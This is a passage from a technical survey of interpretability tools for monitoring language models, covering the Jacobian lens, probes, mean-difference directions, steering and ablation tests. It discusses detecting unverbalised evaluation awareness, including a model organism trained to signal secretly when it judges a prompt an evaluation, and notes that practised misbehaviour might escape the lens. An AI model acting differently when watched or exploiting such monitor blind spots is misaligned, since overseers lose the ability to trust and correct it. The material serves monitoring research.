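None of these audits gives a false-alarm rate. Gurnee and colleagues came closest to testing a monitor when they scored whether Opus 4.6 recognises that it is being evaluated. The score was the lens's average log-probability for "fictional" and "simulation" minus its average for 100 unrelated words. For labels, they used natural-language autoencoders, another interpretability tool, which describes activations in sentences and had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions. The lens score separated these from a sample of 594 others with an AUROC of 0.853.

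This measures agreement between two tools, and both could be wrong in the same places. It also isn't enough for deployment, because positives are so rare that a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 4,700 false flags across all the positions and at most 198 correct ones. The score did respond sensibly when the researchers rewrote prompts to look more like real use, falling on all 11 evaluations. But six of 16 evaluations did not score higher on average than ordinary conversations with Claude.

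Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, built a test with independent labels. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it judged a prompt to be an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They fitted the lens to the original model, so the lens could not learn what the sign meant, and tried 22 ways of combining its scores for evaluation-related words into one number. None reliably distinguished responses with the sign from those without it.

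The test was easy in some ways, because the model relied on conspicuous cues to recognise evaluations. But the methods read activations from before the model wrote the sign, and perhaps sometimes from before it had recognised the evaluation. Fine-tuning may also have moved the relevant directions. Ten linear probes were also unreliable on this test, so the result is not evidence that activation-derived directions would do better.

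For now, the lens is more useful for suggesting what to investigate than for confirming it. Gurnee and colleagues had an automated auditor use the lens to assess 18 claims about a model's reasoning in six transcripts. It performed about as well as an auditor with natural-language autoencoders on four transcripts, even though the correct answers came from the autoencoder study, and worse on the other two. On a transcript about reward hacking, it scored 4.5 out of 10, while the autoencoder auditor scored 10.0, partly because the lens produced a few related words that were too vague to establish what the model had recognised.

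### Concepts without a word

The lens has one direction per token, but many words and most phrases consist of several tokens. "Blackmail" appears only as "black", and "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. The list of tokens also doesn't show how concepts relate. For example, "spider", "legs" and "eight" could describe a question about spiders or a statement that something else has eight legs.

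Gurnee and colleagues tried to cover longer words with a template lens. For each of about 12,700 words, they had Claude write passages that naturally lead up to the word, averaged the activations just before it would appear, subtracted the average for the other words, and whitened the result. This gives a Fisher discriminant, which is computed from activations without gradients, though a mathematical identity connects it to the averaged Jacobian. On two-step questions, the template lens worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, whereas the Jacobian lens became much worse as the words got longer. However, the template lens, like the tuned lens, sometimes showed the answer too early.

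The lens can show only what the model is disposed to put into words, which is a more serious problem for monitoring. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in the right places, which requires keeping track of their length. Yet no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping number directions did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model for a line's length, the numbers appeared in the lens and a swap changed the answer. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a sufficiently practised form of misbehaviour might also bypass the J-space, so the absence of suspicious words in the lens is weak evidence that a model is behaving well.

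### Replications on open models

Anthropic invited commentaries from Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. One of the reviewers, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, replicated some of the findings on an open model and judged the lens clearly useful for generating hypotheses but less useful for confirming them. In a smaller project, *JLence*, a programmer rebuilt the method from its description and ran it on a laptop with Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models of up to nine billion parameters. The Jacobian matched the measured effects of small changes to within about 1–2%, which supports the calculation but not the interpretation of the word lists. *Jacobian Lens* provides ready-made matrices for a number of open models, so others can skip the fitting.

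*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the logit lens beat the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. At the remaining layer, the Jacobian lens ranked the target word 220th and the logit lens ranked it 221st, so neither was useful. More data and further tuning did not change the result. GPT-2 is a small model from 2019 and may do little of the multi-step reasoning that the Jacobian lens is good at showing. But the result is a reason to compare the Jacobian lens on each new model with the logit lens, which requires no fitting.

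### Noise in the early layers

The word lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model. The early layers may not yet contain anything the model could put into words, or the lens may fail to read what is there. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding et al., 2026) found support for the second explanation in Qwen3-8B. It estimated how far the averaged Jacobian departs from an activation's true effect on later outputs, and the error grew with the number of layers between the activation and the output. An early layer has many layers after it, and no single matrix can approximate them well.

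Another method, the R-lens, keeps the averaging but changes the rules of the backward pass. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* reports that the R-lens produces far fewer incoherent words in early layers, and that removing its directions affects the model more than removing the Jacobian lens's directions. It also finds a few concepts that the Jacobian lens never shows. This suggests that at least some of the noise in early layers comes from the Jacobian lens itself.

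### Where the Jacobian's weight concentrates

Yan and colleagues also looked at which pairs of positions contribute most to the average. For a starting position $t$ and an affected position $t'$, they measured

$$E_\ell(t,t') = \left\lVert \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \right\rVert^2 .$$

A small share of the pairs accounted for most of the total, especially in later layers. In many of these strong pairs, $t'$ was equal or close to $t$, so the activation mainly affected the next few words. Others involved a few positions that either influenced many later positions or were influenced by many earlier ones.

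The original lens averages over all pairs, so the weak ones may add noise. Yan and colleagues refitted it with only the strongest pairs and tested it on the six kinds of task from the original paper. They measured recall by counting the combinations of layer and position at which a known intermediate concept appears in the top ten.

| Pairs used | Recall, average of six tasks | Recall, two-step questions |
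|---|---|---|
| All | 18.71 | 16.58 |
| Strongest 50% | 18.60 | 15.58 |
| Strongest 20% | 22.14 | 16.35 |
| Strongest 10% | 22.00 | 15.78 |
| Strongest 1% | 16.45 | 13.26 |
| Only $t' = t$ | 17.07 | 13.28 |
| All except $t' = t$ | 15.02 | 16.75 |

Keeping the strongest 20% raised average recall by about 18%. Much of the gain came from multilingual prompts, and recall on two-step questions did not improve. On those questions, the effects on later positions mattered most. The lens did slightly better without the pairs where $t' = t$ and clearly worse with only those pairs. A monitor for unspoken reasoning might therefore need a different filter from one that maximises average recall.

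The experiment used one model and 200 texts for fitting. The measure counts how often the right concept appears but not how often wrong ones do, so it is unclear whether filtering would reduce a monitor's false alarms.

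## When the two kinds of direction coincide and when they differ

The mean difference, the linear probe and the model gradient can be three different vectors even when a model encodes a concept clearly and uses it. We can see why in an invented model with only three numbers in its activation, where we can calculate each direction exactly.

### A worked example

Suppose a monitor has to detect harmful requests, and the activation is

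$$x = (c + n + m,\; 2s,\; n).$$

Here $c$ is +1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one, and the two are equally common. The phrasing $s$ is +1 if the request is blunt and −1 if it is polite. In the training data, harmful requests tend to be blunt and harmless ones polite, so $s$ agrees with $c$ in 90% of cases. The other two terms are independent Gaussian noise with mean zero, and their variances are 1 for $n$ and 0.25 for $m$. The model's output is a refusal score, the first coordinate minus the third:

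$$f(x) = x_1 - x_3 = c + m .$$

The subtraction cancels $n$, so refusal depends on harmfulness and a little noise. It does not depend on phrasing.

The mean difference between harmful and harmless requests is (2, 3.2, 0). The first coordinate averages 1 in harmful requests and −1 in harmless ones. The phrasing $s$ averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in harmful requests and −0.8 in harmless ones, so the second coordinate averages 1.6 and −1.6. The third averages zero in both groups.

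Fisher's discriminant also needs the covariance within each group. The variance of $s$ within a group is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so the variance of $2s$ is 1.44. The first and third coordinates share the noise $n$, which gives them a covariance of 1. Hence

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1.44 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 3.2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 8 \\ 2.2 \\ -8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

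The model gradient is (1, 0, −1) for every input.

AUROC compares a random harmful request with a random harmless one. Along the gradient, their scores differ by 2 on average, with a noise variance of 0.5, so the harmful one scores higher with probability $\Phi(2/\sqrt{0.5}) \approx 0.998$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the other two directions, the probability depends on how the two requests are phrased:

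| Phrasing of the pair | Share in training | Share if phrasing is independent | Mean difference | Fisher | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful blunt, harmless polite | 81% | 25% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Both the same | 18% | 50% | 0.897 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Harmful polite, harmless blunt | 1% | 25% | 0.003 | 0.896 | 0.998 |
| **AUROC in training** | | | **0.971** | **0.999** | **0.998** |
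| **AUROC if phrasing is independent** | | | **0.699** | **0.973** | **0.998** |

All three directions perform very well in training. Fisher's discriminant is slightly ahead because phrasing helps it overcome the noise $m$, so a developer who chose by AUROC on held-out training data would pick it. Once phrasing no longer correlates with harmfulness, Fisher's discriminant gets slightly worse, the mean difference loses most of its value, and the gradient performs as well as before.

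### Two reasons for the differences

The directions differ because of both the confound and the noise. If the developers remove the confound by collecting equal numbers of blunt and polite requests in each group, the mean difference becomes (2, 0, 0) and Fisher's discriminant becomes (8, 0, −8), which points exactly along the gradient. The mean difference still doesn't point along it, because it is a pattern and doesn't cancel the noise $n$. Its AUROC is now 0.897 regardless of phrasing.

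Fisher's discriminant also approaches the gradient if the confound stays but the model encodes harmfulness more precisely. If $m$ has variance $v$, the discriminant is $(2/v,\; 2.2,\; -2/v)$. At $v = 0.01$ this is (200, 2.2, −200), so phrasing has relatively little weight. The mean difference is (2, 3.2, 0) for any $v$.

Training length also affects a probe's direction. A logistic probe that starts from zero weights gives every example a probability of one half, so with groups of equal size its first training step points along the mean difference. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) similarly reports that the first step from zero or near-zero weights is close to the ideal steering direction in a simple setting where the mean difference recovers that direction. Further training turns the probe towards a filter, so stopping early has much the same effect as a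 large penalty.

### When the model uses the phrasing

Suppose the refusal score is instead the second coordinate, $f(x) = x_2 = 2s$, so that the model refuses blunt requests whether or not they are harmful. The activations, the mean difference and Fisher's discriminant stay the same. But the gradient is now (0, 1, 0), and the projection onto it depends only on the phrasing. In training, this projection ranks 81% of pairs correctly and ties on 18%, which gives an AUROC of 0.90 when ties count as half. When phrasing is independent of harmfulness, the AUROC is 0.5, which is chance.

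The gradient still correctly identifies what the model's output depends on, which is the concept in the first version and the confound in the second. Nothing in the activations distinguishes the two versions, so a developer can't tell from activations alone whether the gradient would make a better monitor than the probe.

The confound can also mislead a test that combines both kinds of direction. The slope of the second refusal score along the mean difference is

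$$(0, 1, 0)\cdot(2, 3.2, 0) = 3.2 ,$$

which seems to show that refusal depends on harmfulness. Along the mean difference from balanced data, (2, 0, 0), the slope is zero. Fel and colleagues make the general point that a measure of reliance is only as precise as the direction one gives it.

### Stein's identity

In the example the gradient was the same for every input. In a real model it varies, so researchers average it, and there is a classical result that relates this average to activation statistics. If the activations $x$ are Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$, then for any reasonably smooth function $f$,

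$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x)] = \Sigma^{-1}\operatorname{Cov}(x, f(x)).$$

This is Stein's identity. The right-hand side is the vector of weights from a least-squares regression of $f(x)$ on the activations. One could therefore obtain the average gradient without a backward pass, by recording activations and outputs and fitting this regression.

The proof for a single coordinate with mean 0 and variance 1 is short. The Gaussian density satisfies $p'(x) = -x\,p(x)$, so integration by parts gives

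$$\mathbb{E}[f'(x)] = \int f'(x)\,p(x)\,dx = -\int f(x)\,p'(x)\,dx = \mathbb{E}[x f(x)].$$

For $f(x) = x^3$, for example, the average slope is $\mathbb{E}[3x^2] = 3$ and the regression weight is $\mathbb{E}[x^4] = 3$.

Yan and colleagues use this identity to explain the Jacobian lens. If activations were Gaussian, the averaged Jacobian would give the best linear prediction of the model's later states from the current activation.

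An average gradient need not equal a concept probe, because the regression predicts the model's output, while a probe predicts a label. In the worked example, regressing the first refusal score on the activations gives (1, 0, −1), but regressing the harmfulness label on them gives a multiple of (8, 2.2, −8).

The two do agree if the labels are the model's own answers. Suppose the model says yes with probability $p(x)$, and one groups prompts by the answer it gave. Let $\pi$ be the overall share of yes answers and $\mu_{\text{yes}}$ and $\mu_{\text{no}}$ the average activations in the two groups. Then $\operatorname{Cov}(x, p(x)) = \pi(1-\pi)(\mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}})$, and for Gaussian activations Stein's identity becomes

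$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla p(x)] = \pi(1-\pi)\,\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}).$$

The right-hand side is Fisher's discriminant, up to its length. This identity also connects the template lens to the averaged Jacobian.

The identity also applies to detector gradients. If a nonlinear detector outputs the true probability of the concept for each activation $x$, its output has the same covariance with $x$ as the label does. So with Gaussian activations, the plain average of its gradients points along Fisher's discriminant, the same direction a linear probe would find. Recursive feature machines can find directions that this average misses because they average squared slopes.

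### Why real models depart from the identity

A concept that a monitor can detect easily tends to split the activations into two clusters, so their distribution is not Gaussian. Suppose a coordinate averages +1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each case. Let the output be −1 when the coordinate is below −0.5, +1 when it is above 0.5, and linear in between. The output depends entirely on the concept, and regressing it on the coordinate gives a weight of 0.99. But almost no activations fall between −0.5 and 0.5, the only range where the gradient is nonzero, so the average gradient is practically zero.

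Outliers can cause the opposite error. Suppose the output is the sum of two independent coordinates, each clipped to the range −1 to +1. The first coordinate is Gaussian with variance 1. The second has the same distribution 99% of the time, but a standard deviation of 100 the other 1%. The average gradient is about (0.68, 0.68), so the output is, on average, equally sensitive to both coordinates. The regression weights are about (0.68, 0.015), because a few enormous values, at which the output has levelled off, dominate the fit for the second coordinate.

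Language models do have such outliers. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the largest values in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-1124-7B are only 30 to 40 and occur in the final layers. When a model has very large values in its middle layers, one or two directions account for 50–90% of the variance in those layers. The residual stream may contribute to this, since each layer adds to the previous state instead of replacing it. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) gives conditions under which activations stay nearly Gaussian if layers replace the state, and argues that they need not stay nearly Gaussian if layers add to it.

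Yan and colleagues derive an exact formula for the gap. Write $p$ for the density of the activations and $\mu$ for their mean, and let $r(x) = \nabla \log p(x) + \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$, which is zero everywhere only if the activations are Gaussian. Then

$$\Sigma^{-1}\operatorname{Cov}(x, f(x)) - \mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - \mathbb{E}f(x))\, r(x)\big].$$

The gap is therefore large only if the output varies with the departure from the Gaussian shape. A second error remains even when the gap is zero, because a straight line cannot reproduce a curved function. The error that grew with distance from the output in Qwen3-8B combines these two. It adds an error in the output to an error in the slope, which have different units, so its trend across layers is more informative than its size.

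*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* objects to the Gaussian explanation because of the outliers. It also points out that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians it averages. In four open models, the singular values of the average, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches different directions, differed visibly from those of individual Jacobians. A direction can also dominate the average without having much variance. In the worked example, the gradient direction has less than 9% of the total variance, so a principal component analysis of the activations would rank it behind the phrasing.

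A further difficulty is that activations fill only part of the space. Suppose two coordinates are always equal. A model that outputs the first and a model that outputs the second then agree on every input, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1). In *How to track your tangent space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that, under mild conditions, two functions can agree on every activation that occurs and still have different average Jacobians. Activation statistics can't reveal such a difference. They also show that, in an idealised model of concepts as sparse directions, the part of the Jacobian along the data is a kind of mean difference. It maps each concept to the weighted average output with the concept minus the weighted average output without it. In the three language models they tested, most of the Jacobian lens's useful signal came from the other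 part, which depends on how the model would respond to activations that never occur. They had expected the part along the data to account for the lens's success.

Finally, the identity assumes that the output depends on $x$ alone. In a transformer, the later layers also use activations at earlier tokens, which are correlated with $x$. A regression on $x$ attributes some of their influence to $x$, but the gradient with respect to $x$ does not.

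### Directions for measuring and for intervening

In the balanced version of the worked example, adding the mean difference (2, 0, 0) to the activation of a harmless request gives exactly the activation the request would have had if only its harmfulness had changed. The gradient (1, 0, −1) is better for measuring harmfulness, but adding it also lowers the third coordinate. If the model used that coordinate to set the length of its reply, steering along the gradient would change the length too.

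*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proves that this distinction holds generally at a model's final layer. Each word's vector there is its row in the unembedding matrix. If the difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king" is parallel to the difference for "woman" and "man", their common direction $\gamma_W$ measures gender. For any such pair, the log-odds of the female word against the male one are proportional to the activation's projection onto $\gamma_W$. The gradient of the difference between the two words' scores points along $\gamma_W$, so the measuring direction is a model gradient.

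The intervening direction $\lambda_W$ is the direction in which the activation moves when a prompt changes from "He is the monarch of England" to "She is the monarch of England", provided that nothing but gender changes. The two directions satisfy

$$\lambda_W \cdot \gamma_W > 0, \qquad \lambda_W \cdot \gamma_Z = 0$$

for every concept $Z$ that can vary independently of gender, such as language. So a push along $\lambda_W$ makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" but leaves the odds of "king" against the French "roi" alone. In the toy model, the measuring directions are (1, 0, −1) for harmfulness, (0, 1, 0) for phrasing and (0, 0, 1) for length. The only intervening direction for harmfulness that meets the conditions is (1, 0, 0).

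Park and colleagues point out that a linear probe can rely on features that are only correlated with the concept. If French texts were disproportionately about men, for example, a probe for gender could learn to use the language of the text, but $\gamma_W$ would not include it. The worked example had the same problem, with a weight of 2.2 on phrasing.

### The inner product that relates them

To convert one kind of direction into the other, Park and colleagues replace the ordinary dot product between measuring directions with $\gamma^\top M \gamma'$. They require the matrix $M$ to make the measuring directions of independent concepts perpendicular. If the model has enough such concepts, then with suitable lengths

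$$\lambda_W = M \gamma_W .$$

For the toy model, one suitable matrix is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Because nobody has a list of all the independent concepts in a language model, Park and colleagues assume that such concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary, and use $M = \operatorname{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$. Other matrices would also satisfy their conditions, and Park and colleagues give no principle for choosing among them.

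In tests on LLaMA-2, the differences between paired words lined up with a common direction much better than differences between random words did for 26 of 27 concepts. The intervening directions also worked as predicted in the examples tested. After "Long live the", the model's top choice was "king". A push along the converted gender direction changed it to "queen", and stronger pushes removed "king" from the top five. The same direction raised "queen" relative to "king" without changing "King" relative to "king".

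The evidence that $M$ captures meaning is weaker. The vectors for independent concepts were nearly perpendicular, but so are most unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* examines this approach and a later extension to categories and hierarchies. It reports that the extension's perpendicular structure appears practically everywhere, even where it should not.

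The cosine similarity between a gradient and a mean difference also depends on the choice of inner product. In the balanced toy model, it is 0.71. Recording the third coordinate in units ten times smaller changes the gradient to (1, 0, −0.1) and raises the cosine to 0.995, although the model computes the same outputs. A low cosine is therefore poor evidence that the two directions represent different concepts. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues more generally that the hypothesis of linear concepts is a family of hypotheses, which differ in the representations they treat as the same. However, Mackey and colleagues note that the ordinary geometry is not completely arbitrary in a transformer, because its normalisation steps depend on an activation's ordinary length.

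A single matrix $M$ may also be too simple. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) call adding a probe's weights to an activation a "type mismatch". They convert the weights first, and recompute the conversion at each step of steering. The conversion again uses the inverse covariance of the word vectors, but weights each word by its current probability. They steered Gemma-3-4B towards third-person verbs after a text ending in "to build and". Adding the unconverted weights moved much of the probability to unrelated words such as "to" partway through steering, while adding the converted weights moved it from "maintain" to "maintains". The conversion becomes unreliable when one next word has nearly all the probability, because the covariance is then close to zero in most directions. They therefore add a small constant to the covariance before inverting it.

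Both studies cover only the final layer, where the word vectors define what the output measures. Monitors usually read earlier layers, which have no comparable set of vectors for calculating $M$.

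## Testing whether the model uses a direction

The most direct way to test whether a model uses a direction is to change its activations along that direction and see what happens to the output. Researchers usually do this by steering, which adds the direction, or by ablation, which removes it. Neither test is conclusive, and a direction can pass one and fail the other.

### Why successful steering is weak evidence

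Suppose a model's decision to refuse depends on its activation along a direction $w$, where harmful and harmless requests typically differ by 2. A researcher finds another direction $v$ that is almost perpendicular to $w$, with a cosine of 0.05. Moving the activation by 40 along $v$ also moves it by 40 × 0.05 = 2 along $w$, so the model starts refusing harmless requests. This change in behavior shows only that $v$ and $w$ are not exactly perpendicular.

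A confound can have the same effect with a smaller push. In the second version of the earlier worked example, the refusal score was the bluntness coordinate, $x_2$. Adding the mean difference between harmful and harmless requests, (2, 3.2, 0), raises that score by 3.2, even though the model does not use harmfulness to compute it.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, used Alpaca-7B to show that steering evidence can look strong and still mislead. The model has 1,024 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. They used probes to choose the 16 heads that best separated truthful from untruthful answers. Adding mean differences at these heads made the model more truthful, while doing the same at random heads often had no noticeable effect. But when they optimised the edits by gradient descent, random heads often worked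 just as well as the chosen ones. They also tried editing 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of these were as effective as fine-tuning across all the heads, and none of the five had a high probe accuracy.

Many different vectors can also have the same steering effect. If the model's Jacobian maps a vector $v_0$ to zero, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect on the output, at least for small pushes. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) tested this for five traits in two models. For sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, the mean difference and the first principal component had a cosine of −0.54, yet the steered outputs differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. The difference could also be this small if neither vector had much effect, so the experiment is less convincing than the algebra.

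### Amnesic probing

If a model uses a concept, removing that concept from its activations should change its output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied this test to BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear classifier to read a grammatical property from the activations, projected out the directions it relied on, and trained a new classifier on what remained. They repeated this until no classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. One round would not have been enough, because a classifier's weights are a filter, and the concept can still be readable after that filter is removed.

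They then had BERT predict words from the altered activations. Its accuracy had been 94% before the removal.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word accuracy | Word accuracy with random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
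| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could read where phrases start from BERT's activations, but removing this information did not harm BERT's predictions. Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing the same number of random directions, so BERT seems to use it. The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret because removing them took out 738 of the activations' 768 dimensions, and removing almost any 738 would ruin the predictions.

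Elazar and colleagues also checked whether they had removed more than the intended property. They supplied the correct labels as an extra input and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations. The results also depended on the task. When BERT had to predict hidden words, removing phrase boundaries reduced accuracy by about one point.

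*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) describes a good removal as complete, leaving no trace of the concept, and selective, leaving other properties unchanged. Projecting out a monitor's single direction may leave traces of the concept and also change other properties. A direction that detects a concept well is also not necessarily a good one to ablate. In tests on a model's last layer, *Centered Ablation* (2026) found that the most discriminative direction was the least effective one to ablate.

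### Directions that pass one test and fail another

In April 2026, an independent researcher tested mean differences and logistic probes for detection, steering and ablation. The behaviours were refusal and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. All the directions could steer, and nearly all could detect the behaviour, but several failed the ablation test:

| Behaviour and model | Removing the mean difference reduces it | Removing the logistic direction reduces it |
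|---|---|---|
| Refusal, Llama-3 | yes | yes |
| Refusal, Gemma-2 | no | yes |
| Sycophancy, Llama-3 | yes | no |
| Refusal, Mistral-7B | no | at one of four checkpoints |

In Gemma-2, ablating the mean-difference direction increased refusals by 3 percentage points. The researcher then removed the direction of greatest variation within each group, a partial form of whitening, and recomputed the mean difference. Ablating this new direction reduced refusals by 17 points, which suggests that the original direction contained a large confound.

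The first version of the worked example, in which refusal depended on harmfulness and not on phrasing, shows how this can happen. Its refusal score was $x_1 - x_3$, and the same mean difference, (2, 3.2, 0), consisted largely of bluntness. Projecting it out changes the score to about

$$0.72x_1 - 0.45x_2 - x_3 .$$

On new requests, where phrasing is unrelated to harmfulness, the average gap between harmful and harmless requests falls only from 2 to 1.44. The average refusal score for polite harmful requests rises from 1 to 1.62.

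The researcher proposed comparing the ordinary and whitened mean differences before the ablation test, and using the whitened one if their cosine similarity is below 0.8. This threshold came from the same data as the results and is based on only two behaviours, so it may not apply to others.

Some directions pass both tests. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) found a direction that made a model's responses derail when added. Removing it reduced derailed responses from 21 to 9 of 50 in one experiment and from 23 to 5 of 50 in another, while removing a random direction changed almost nothing. The study removed the direction at all 80 layers because later layers can otherwise add it back.

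A direction can also pass ablation and fail steering. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B pairs of prompts about cause and effect with opposite answers, and found a direction along which the activations differed. Removing it reduced the difference between the model's outputs for the two prompts by 96%, but moving the activation along it by up to two standard deviations barely changed the answers. Copying the whole activation from a matching question corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers, so one direction was not enough.

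The 96% may overstate the role of the answer itself. A method that erases everything a linear probe could use to read the answer reduced the difference by only 22%, so the direction probably also contained other differences between the paired prompts.

### A truth probe split into features

Even a direction that passes the ablation test can consist largely of parts the model does not use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis et al., 2026) examines one such direction in Gemma-2-9B. The model was instructed to answer incorrectly when judging whether factual statements about cities, inventors and other subjects were true or false. A probe at layer 20 distinguished true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. Projecting out the probe's direction changed 18.1% of the model's answers.

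They split the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite an activation $h$ as a sum of a few active features from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i d_i , \qquad w^\top h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w^\top d_i).$$

Here $d_i$ is the fixed direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is how active it is, and $w$ is the probe's direction. The dictionary had 16,384 features. Tiwari and colleagues ranked them in two ways:

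- by alignment with the probe, $|w^\top d_i|$;
- by the model's gradient, the average size of $\partial M/\partial f_i$, where $M$ is the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False".

The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features and 22 of their top 200. The overlap is far larger than expected by chance (0.6 and 2.4), but most of the features best aligned with the probe were not among those the output was most sensitive to.

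To test the features, they subtracted $f_i d_i$ from the activation for each feature in a set. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still always answered "True" or "False", so the flips did not come from general damage. The contrast was smaller when they ranked the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, where removing shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5%.

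The flip rate peaked at 31% with 96 shared features and fell to 10% with 126, because the lowest-ranked features moved the answer in the opposite direction.

Another comparison used sets of exactly 16 features:

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared by both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
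| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest model gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The set in the top row comes from learning a weight for each feature so that the weighted features reproduce the probe's score, with a penalty that favours using few features. This method accounts for how active each feature is. The set's flip rate was nearly three times that of the alignment ranking, and it had almost the same effect as removing the whole direction.

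This makes sense because removing a feature changes the probe's score by $f_i(w^\top d_i)$ and the model's output by roughly $f_i$ times the output's gradient with respect to $f_i$. Both original rankings ignore $f_i$. A feature can have a large gradient but be almost always inactive, so removing it usually has no effect. The comparison did not include a ranking by gradient times activation, so it doesn't show that probes identify the important features better than model gradients do.

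The shared features seem to promote the answer "True", whether or not it is correct. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers flipped from "True" to "False" and only 4 flipped the other way. The model had initially answered "True" to 710 of the statements, which accounts for some of the imbalance. Factual accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the flips were not a return to honesty.

These results come from one model, layer and task. The method also fails if the autoencoder misses the information the probe uses. Tiwari and colleagues found that the autoencoder preserved only 26% of the margin of a probe that detects cheating in code, so removing the autoencoder's features hardly affected the probe's predictions on the original activations.

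### Counting objects in images

Information can also be easy to read at a place where the model no longer uses it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count squares and rectangles. This kind of model has one token for each patch of the image, plus a CLS token from which it makes its prediction. To test a token's influence, they used activation patching, which replaces information instead of deleting it. They copied the token's activation from one image into another with a different number of objects.

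In the middle layers, linear probes could not read the count accurately from the tokens of individual objects, but these tokens still influenced the answer. When Huang and Chang copied the token of a square from an image with two objects onto the same square in an image with one, the prediction changed from 1 to 2. In the final layers, probes read the count from object tokens with over 90% accuracy, but copying those tokens had no effect. Probes on the CLS token also reached about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying it changed the prediction only in the final layers.

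Part of this follows from the architecture, since after the last layer object tokens cannot affect a prediction that depends only on the CLS token. The middle-layer result is more surprising, and Huang and Chang suggest that attention combines weak information about the count from several tokens. They tested only 20 pairs of images in one small model, but the result is a reason for caution about choosing a monitor's layer by probe accuracy, since the most accurate layer may contain information that no later step uses.

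### Self-repair

A model may depend on a component even if ablating it has little effect, because later layers can compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports this compensation when whole attention layers are ablated, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures it for individual attention heads. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct word's score, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

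They found self-repair in many later heads, across several families of models. It varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. Perhaps 30% of it came from normalisation. Removing a head's output tends to make the residual stream shorter, so the final normalisation step, which divides by the stream's length, amplifies what remains.

The compensation may also have existed before the ablation. Suppose one component adds 3 to the score of the correct answer, and a later component always subtracts half of what the first adds. Together they contribute 1.5. Ablating the first component removes both the 3 it added and the 1.5 subtraction, so the score falls by only 1.5. This looks like repair, although the later component follows the same rule before and after the ablation.

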